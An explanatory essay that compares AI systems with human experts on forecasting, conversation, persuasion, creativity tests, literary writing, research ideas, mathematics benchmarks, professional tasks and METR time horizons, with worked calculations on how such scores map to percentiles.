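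Long-range decisions are harder still to test. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, while a company planning a factory or a government planning a pension system has to look decades ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Some events may also be unpredictable for everyone, as the weather is beyond about 15 days. The base rate is the best forecast available for such events, so an expert can do no better than a beginner who looks it up.

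## Fluency in language and creative work

Tests of language and creativity depend much more on other people's reactions than tests of forecasting do. A forecast can eventually be checked against events, but there is no equally definite way to check whether a letter is clear or a story is original.

Fluency covers at least four abilities: writing grammatical sentences with well-chosen words, understanding other people's words, adapting to a listener, and keeping a long text coherent. Burnell and colleagues spread these over several of their ten faculties. Grammar and word choice belong to generation, and comprehension belongs to perception. Explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient also requires social cognition, and writing a 300-page report requires planning and memory. Burnell and colleagues separate expressing an idea from having a good one, so a well-written letter that asks for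 the wrong thing could still score well on generation.

They require mastery of only one language for comprehension. They count the number of languages a system knows as part of memory, and picking up a new one as part of learning. A system that reads English very well and Māori badly would therefore lose nothing on reading comprehension. It could score lower under "Levels of AGI". If testers count writing in Māori as a task, they have to compare the system with people literate and fluent in Māori, which requires a separate sample of writers and separate judges.

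A language model learns usage from examples, so it probably writes less well in languages with few of them. The human comparisons in the rest of this section don't measure this difference because the participants worked in English, so a high rank in those studies is not evidence that a model would rank highly in a language such as Māori.

### Conversation and the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in the three-party form that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would pick the AI as the person half the time.

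| System | Picked as the human, all games | By students | By online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, interrogators judged it to be the human much more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, the same model won only half as many games. Both prompts included instructions to convince the interrogator that the model was human, the rules of the game, and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The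 model played the part very well, but the researchers had worked out which part would suit the audience, which a fluent person usually has to do alone.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Some correctly identified a person because the person didn't know something that an AI would. The test is therefore an odd measure of expert fluency, since a system can fail by writing too well or knowing too much.

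The 73% is also not a percentile. It is the share of short contests that the model won against individual students and online workers, in front of judges who picked even ELIZA nearly a quarter of the time. Nobody selected the human witnesses for skill with words, so the result compares GPT-4.5 with ordinary adults. (A separate objection, that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies, concerns what any test of behaviour can prove.)

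### Persuasion against trained people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) used much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

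| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads use the AI systems' pooled result, and the last uses their result in the same experiment as the coached debaters.

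The first row compares AI with ordinary adults, as the Turing test does, and the other rows compare it with skilled adults. The tournament group is especially useful for Level 3 (Expert), because Hackenburg and colleagues invited roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants and measured them again in new conversations. The AI systems beat that group's average. They also beat a group of debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's. The canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each, did about as well as the tournament group, so the top tenth can't be identified by profession alone.

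AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, this number predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a claim was false.

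Tying with coached champions is still an Expert result for typed political argument, even without the advantage in speed. But the result shows skill at persuasion, and a writer can persuade people without explaining a subject well. A doctor or teacher who overwhelmed people with claims, some of them inaccurate, would be bad at the job.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither Claude's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from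 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. All the conversations took place by text between strangers, and people may be more persuasive in person or with someone who already trusts them.

### What counts as creative

By the usual definition, a creative product is both novel and of high quality. This rules out a page of random letters, which is worthless, and a perfect copy of a sonnet, which isn't new.

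Burnell and colleagues give this definition and explain why they did not make creativity an eleventh faculty. Quality is subjective, differs between fields, and is hardest to judge when a work has features nobody has seen before. They add that novelty and quality can be seen as general features of intelligent behaviour, in which case a separate faculty would count them twice. They prefer to test abilities that contribute to creative work: switching between ways of thinking, producing a wide variety of ideas, knowing about the world and solving problems.

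The first reason is a real obstacle, and the results for literary writing below support it. The second is less convincing. A person can be knowledgeable, flexible and good at solving problems and still write dull stories, and nobody has shown that scores on the contributing abilities predict which people or systems will do good creative work. A tester who follows the Levels of AGI still has to measure creativity, because it is on Morris and colleagues' list.

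### How tests of divergent thinking work

Most comparisons of AI and human creativity use tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using a brick as a paperweight. Human raters usually score the answers, so the result depends partly on the raters. It can also depend on how many ideas a participant lists, which creativity researchers call fluency, a different meaning from fluency in language.

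The Divergent Association Task does without raters. Participants write ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. It then calculates a similarity for every pair, which is close to 1 for words with similar uses and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ten words make 45 pairs. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, calculate the score as:

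score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs)

An average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80, close to the mean of 80.86 for the 26,585 people in the sample. Replacing "cat" in a list that already contains "dog" changes nine of the 45 pairs. If the new word is on average 0.1 less similar to the other nine words, the score rises by 9 × 0.1 × 100 ÷ 45 = 2 points.

The formula measures novelty but not quality, since the words don't have to serve any purpose. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), by Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, makes this criticism and compares language models with two uncreative programs. One draws words at random from a dictionary database, and the other is designed to get a high score. In people, scores on the task tend to rise with scores on other tests of creativity, so a short word list can indicate a broader ability, but that relationship may not hold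 for a machine.

Nakajima and colleagues also tried a revised task that accounts for appropriateness. Families of smaller models often ranked as the most creative, while advanced families gave more appropriate but less novel answers. The researchers hypothesize that training models to be helpful pushes them toward such answers.

### The most creative tenth of people

In the largest human comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) gave the ten-word task to models released up to June 2025 and compared the results with those of 100,000 English speakers, balanced for age and sex. Several models beat the human average, but none beat the average of the more creative half of the people, and the most creative tenth scored higher still.

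The study reports group averages, which differ from percentile thresholds. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth is at about the 96th. A model could therefore reach the Expert threshold, the 90th percentile, and still score below the average of the top tenth. These models also scored below the average of the top half, so they were below the 90th percentile.

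Luck can also inflate the scores of the top human groups. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ranked people on the same test they used for the comparison, so the top tenth includes people who happened to think of a good list that day. Their average would probably drop on a second attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by choosing their best persuaders in one set of conversations and measuring them in another.

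A model's rank can change a great deal with its settings. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a high temperature, GPT-4 averaged 85.6 in the 2026 study, above 72% of the people, which would make it Competent on this task. But *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored above 96% of people when it always chose the most likely word, which would make it Expert. Chen and Ding found that randomness helped other models but not GPT-4, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it helped GPT-4 considerably.

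Findings in the wider literature conflict just as much. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, review research up to June 2026 and conclude that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that range runs from the 69th percentile to above the 99th, or from Competent to Exceptional. They caution that the number of ideas affects the scores and that the best people still do better in large samples. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions mainly to differences in method, and tests more creative and less creative people separately instead of treating humans as one group.

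Making models larger may not be enough to reach expert level in creative work. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion weights, and asked each for 700 lists of words. Scores rose by about 1.5 points on average for every tenfold increase in size, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote film synopses. These results concern only size, and developers can also improve a model by changing how they train it.

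Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared short pieces of writing, using a similar measure of how far apart the words in a text are in meaning. Human haikus and synopses scored higher than the models'. But haikus traditionally describe nature, and the human writers seem to have followed that convention less strictly, which may have raised their scores. A writer can therefore score higher on a measure of divergence by ignoring the assignment. A high rank on one creativity test also doesn't guarantee good creative writing. The paper cites research that put GPT-4 in the top 1% for originality on a classic set of creativity tests, and other research in which models' stories passed tests of creative writing 3 to 10 times less often than professional writers' stories.

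### Literary writing

Asking readers which of two texts is better is closer to how people normally judge creative work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers trained in leading American master's programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

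Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. Twenty-eight of the readers had the same kind of training as the writers, and 516 were general readers with a college education. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | Prompted AI: better writing | Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned AI: better writing |
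|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper reports results for prompted models as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage a fraction *p* of the time, the ratio is (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))², so the published ratio of 0.13 for writing quality means they chose it 27% of the time.

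Trained readers clearly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, partly because the models used so many clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés. Software that detects AI writing identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers slightly preferred the fine-tuned models to the human writers. The median cost was $81 per author.

The level this represents depends on the comparison group. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better than a typical trained writer, which suggests at least Competent among trained writers, but winning 58% of pairs doesn't put it in the top tenth of that group. Among all literate adults, the same passages would probably be far above the 90th percentile. The task also favoured the model, because further training on an author's books prepares it to imitate that author, while few of the human writers would produce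 their best work in someone else's voice.

A 450-word passage also can't show whether a model can keep a plot and a theme together over a whole book. Chakrabarty and colleagues remarked in 2025, without testing it, that models could not yet do this by themselves over thousands of words, and they expected that to change. The models in the study are now old, so its findings on readers' preferences are more informative than its ranking of prompted AI.

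### Research ideas before and after the work

Researchers can find out whether an idea is good by trying it. Chenglei Si and others asked experts to compare research ideas from people with ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system consulted existing papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated its ideas as more novel than the human ones.

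Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or AI idea without revealing its source. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers out of 10.

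| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas the differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores did fall by significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas' final lead is also significant on every measure except novelty if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

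The comparison group is right for an Expert claim, since the human ideas came from researchers in the field. But the study doesn't rank the AI among those researchers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well behind today's models. Its more lasting finding is that, for most measures, the scores experts gave an idea at the start were only weakly related to the scores it got at the end. AI ideas rated more exciting at the start tended to be rated less exciting at the end. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, because they don't yet have the results that a paper would report.

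A test of creative research therefore has to include carrying out the research, which makes it slow and expensive. Mathematics is partly an exception, because software can check some proofs. Fiction has no equivalent of an experiment, so only other readers can correct a reader's first opinion.

### Many answers from one model

Rating works individually can also hide how much they resemble each other. In the ten-word task, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues counted how many lists contained each word. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of those by GPT-4-turbo, a later version. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. If lists are independent, two GPT-4 lists will both contain "microscope" 49% of the time (0.7²), while two people's lists will both contain "car" about once in 5,100 pairs. Even if each of GPT-4's lists scores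 well, a large collection of them will repeat many of the same ideas.

The literature review in *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes the same pattern in fiction, where individual stories by models may seem creative but are very alike as a group. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) extends the question to science by comparing the distribution of models' research ideas with that of ideas in published papers.

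*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that language models give such similar answers to open-ended questions that they threaten human creativity in the long term. In its main example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two groups. Huang and colleagues likewise report a trade-off between novelty and typicality. Not everyone accepts the evidence for a hivemind.

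Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the metaphors and did not find two groups. They also object that the original paper compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than one about time and one about soup, so some of the measured similarity comes from the question. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, although the original paper had concluded that the remedy must come from training. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

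The objection about unrelated questions does not apply to the word counts, because people and models did the same task. The counts are therefore better evidence of sameness, though only for word lists and older models. Raising GPT-4's temperature reduced the repetition, so the problem depends partly on how people run a model. For an Expert rating, testers should collect many answers from the system and the same number from different people, then compare both the variety of the two sets and the quality of each answer.

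### Whether creativity has a 90th percentile

A percentile requires an order from worst to best, and judges of creative work often disagree about the order. In the literary study, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With two equally likely choices, two readers agree a fraction 0.5 + κ ÷ 2 of the time. The table applies this formula to the readers' ratings of writing quality for the prompted models. The last column shows how many readers a panel needs for its average rating to correlate at about 0.8 with that of another panel of the same size, treating kappa as the correlation between two readers.

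| Readers | Kappa | How often two readers agree | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | 0.41 | About 70% | 6 |
| General | 0.08 | 54% | 46 |

Two general readers agree barely more often than they would by chance. But a large enough panel of them still produces a fairly stable average, so a percentile can be meaningful despite this disagreement if the test uses enough judges.

Using too few judges pushes a good system's rank towards the middle. A system whose stories are truly at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the human average. If testers average its score over hundreds of stories, the judges' errors cancel out. But if each human writer submits one story to one reader, the errors spread the human scores out and shrink the system's measured lead to 1.28 × √κ standard deviations. The system would then appear at the 79th percentile with a trained reader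 and at the 64th with a general reader.

Adding more judges doesn't settle whether models write better than a typical trained writer when groups of readers prefer different writing. Trained readers chose the prompted models' writing 27% of the time and general readers chose it 57% of the time, so the models did worse than a typical trained writer with the first group and better with the second. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but wouldn't remove the difference. If testers pooled the groups, the result would depend on how many readers they had recruited from each.

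Majority preferences sometimes don't produce a ranking. If one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no story is the best. Scores out of 10 avoid this cycle, but they require one reader's 7 to mean the same as another's.

Replacing human judges with AI ones doesn't solve this either. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts rate the same texts, GPT-4's ratings were more consistent with each other, but consistent ratings can all share the same mistake. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that AI reviewers of scientific papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, which is half of the definition of creativity.

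The 90th percentile of creativity in general is therefore not well defined, but narrower versions can be. For example, testers could check whether a system writes better short fiction than 90% of trained writers, as judged by trained readers, provided they choose the writers, the readers and the assignment before seeing any stories. Since general readers might rank the same system quite differently, testers should publish a separate percentile for each group of readers.

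## Problem solving at a professional standard

People can check the results of much professional problem solving, just as they can check whether a bridge holds. But most tests begin after someone has done part of the expert's job. When a client complains that a footbridge sways, a structural engineer has to find out whether anything is wrong, which measurements would reveal it, and which repair the client can afford. An examiner who turns this case into a question supplies the measurements, leaves out irrelevant facts, and guarantees that an answer exists.

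The engineer may also work on the case for days. She may have to abandon a theory after a week, and she has to check her result without an answer key. A system that answers the examiner's question as well as the best tenth of engineers has shown only some of the abilities her job requires.

### Questions written by experts

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, took its goal from the DeepMind ladder and has "Expert AGI" in its title. It contains 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, each combining text with an image such as a chart, a medical scan or a circuit diagram. The problems come from exams, textbooks and professional materials, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), and some are multiple choice while others are open-ended.

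GPT-4V, a leading model of 2023, answered 56% correctly. The human "experts" were 90 final-year college students, three for each subject, who could consult their textbooks and scored between 76% and 89%. These students know far more about their subjects than most adults, but few have practised the profession. Outscoring all of them would show that a model is very good at college exams, which is weaker evidence of expert-level AGI than outperforming nine in ten working doctors or engineers.

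Later tests used harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by experts from over 100 fields. Its organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low initial scores. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest group of problems is called Tier 4.

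| Test | Best score when new | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 5% (early 2025) | About 25% (October 2025) |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (2024) | About 25% (October 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The first two later scores, now a year old, come from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 result, achieved after Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems. Astra then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

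None of these scores is a percentile. Humanity's Last Exam is especially hard to convert into one, because nobody is an expert in 100 fields. A system could outscore every person on the whole exam and still do worse than a classicist on the classics questions. Tier 4 is easier to interpret, because mathematicians wrote its problems to challenge specialists, and most people with a mathematics degree could not solve them in a reasonable time. Astra's Tier 4 score is therefore good evidence that it performs at the Expert level or above on set questions in mathematics, even without a measured rank.

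### Problems nobody had solved

An answer key helps a system even if the system never sees it, because the question's writer has made sure that the problem has an answer and that known methods can reach it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test without this guarantee. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered both significant and difficult.

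A model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. All 338 unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget.

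The gap between 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems exists partly because the Erdős problems had resisted mathematicians for years. A model can also get full marks on FrontierMath for a correct final answer, whereas Lean requires a complete formal proof, which can take far more work than the discovery. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

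Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and different software. These do not count towards its score, but they show how much results vary. Astra solved three more problems this way. It had solved the first two in every attempt (six of six and four of four), but it solved one of the new problems in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. Every solution to the new problems cost more than $300, which is more than the official budget allowed. Astra solved none of the remaining 63 problems, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

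By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions from any solver, with any budget and any number of attempts, so it is not a benchmark score.

Solving an open problem is evidence that a system has reached the Expert level, because specialists had tried the problem and failed. But a system that solves none could still outperform nine in ten mathematicians, because they would solve none either. The test also doesn't cover two parts of a researcher's job, since Bloom chose the problems and Lean checked whether the model's proof was right.

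### Whole assignments

Software can rarely check professional work the way it can check a proof. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and completed the tasks themselves. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a human's work with an AI's without knowing which was which.

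The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Most models lost mainly because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost more often because of formatting.

A system's win rate can differ from its percentile among professionals because the quality of anyone's work varies from one assignment to the next. A system as good as the median professional should win about half its comparisons. One at the 90th percentile would win 90% if everyone's work were perfectly consistent, but only about 77% if that variation is as large as the differences in skill between professionals and both follow a bell curve. Claude's 47.6%, which includes ties, therefore suggests at most roughly median work on these assignments, well short of Expert.

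OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. That gain doesn't measure how often the model matches a professional.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Remote Labor Index*, published in the same month as GDPval. They gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Evaluators compared the agent's work with what a paid freelancer had delivered, and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

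Many of the failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, left out parts of the project or produced work of poor quality. Some of the work was inconsistent; for example, a house looked different from one view to the next.

Part of the gap between GDPval's 47.6% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% comes from what counts as success. In GDPval, a model wins if its work is better than one professional's, even if both versions have flaws. In the Remote Labor Index, the work has to be good enough for the client. The projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a project needs five pieces of work, and an agent gets each right 47.6% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 2.4% of the time (0.476⁵). This is close to 2.5% only by coincidence, because winning a comparison isn't the same as satisfying a client, but the calculation shows how an agent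 that gets each part right about half the time can fail on almost every project.

The kind of work also affects the results. Many GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models can produce as text or code, while many freelance projects need a designer to look at a building or a video repeatedly and correct what looks wrong. Neither result is a general success rate for "professional work", and both are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

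Both tests also start from a finished brief. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in actual workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and goals change as people work. Epoch AI has tried six newer models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. This result shows that a model can lead a capability index without producing acceptable work, although one employer's standard is not the 90th percentile of a profession.

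### When the research has no fixed target

Research tests judgement more severely, because researchers have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a finished but unpublished paper. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't have seen the answers in their training data, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

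There were two such questions. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to powerful processors and the web.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that the researchers had to fix one software bug. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

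The papers themselves were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes:

- **Judgement.** The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial sets of data, and then treated weak negative results as important findings.
- **Creativity.** When an idea failed, they narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
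- **Backtracking.** One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a seventh, although it had 110 hours left.
- **Use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.
- **Instructions.** They forgot rules that they had acknowledged earlier, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

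The agents repeatedly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human experts. But its reports mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats to the papers and kept the flawed experiments. An expert who checks her work has to find the faults and recognize which ones would make the project fail.

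Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software to check whether the original harness had caused the poor results. Sol found a better dataset, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, though in the opposite way, by spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

These are two case studies, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. For an Expert rating, the larger limitation is that no human researcher tried to answer the same question with the same budget in six days. Most people who work in machine learning might also fail to write a good NeurIPS paper in a week. The results show that the agents' judgement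 was much weaker than their engineering, but not how many researchers would have done better.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found a similar weakness. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which adds longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

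A clear target makes research easier for AI, but people may still be cheaper for larger improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models, with up to $10,000 each, worked on a public project to speed up the training of a small language model. People working on the project spend very roughly $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed. Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated that AI was better value than human labour only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

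### How time horizons work

METR's best-known measure expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It relies on estimates for the rest.
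2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it falls to 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of two-hour task, because METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

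The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons shows how its reliability changes with task length. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*). This equals 80% when *t* = *h* × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

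METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. If the model's chance of failure were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The figures for the two earlier models in the table come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes METR's results.

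| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the chance of failure were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, more than tripled. The 80% horizon, the length it completes four times out of five, grew by only about a third.

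METR's curve has the form 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*), where a smaller *b* makes the curve flatter. For Opus 4.5, the two published horizons imply a *b* of about 0.58. The next table compares the resulting curve with a constant chance of failure.

| Length of task for a person | Success if the chance of failure were constant | Success on the curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
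| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

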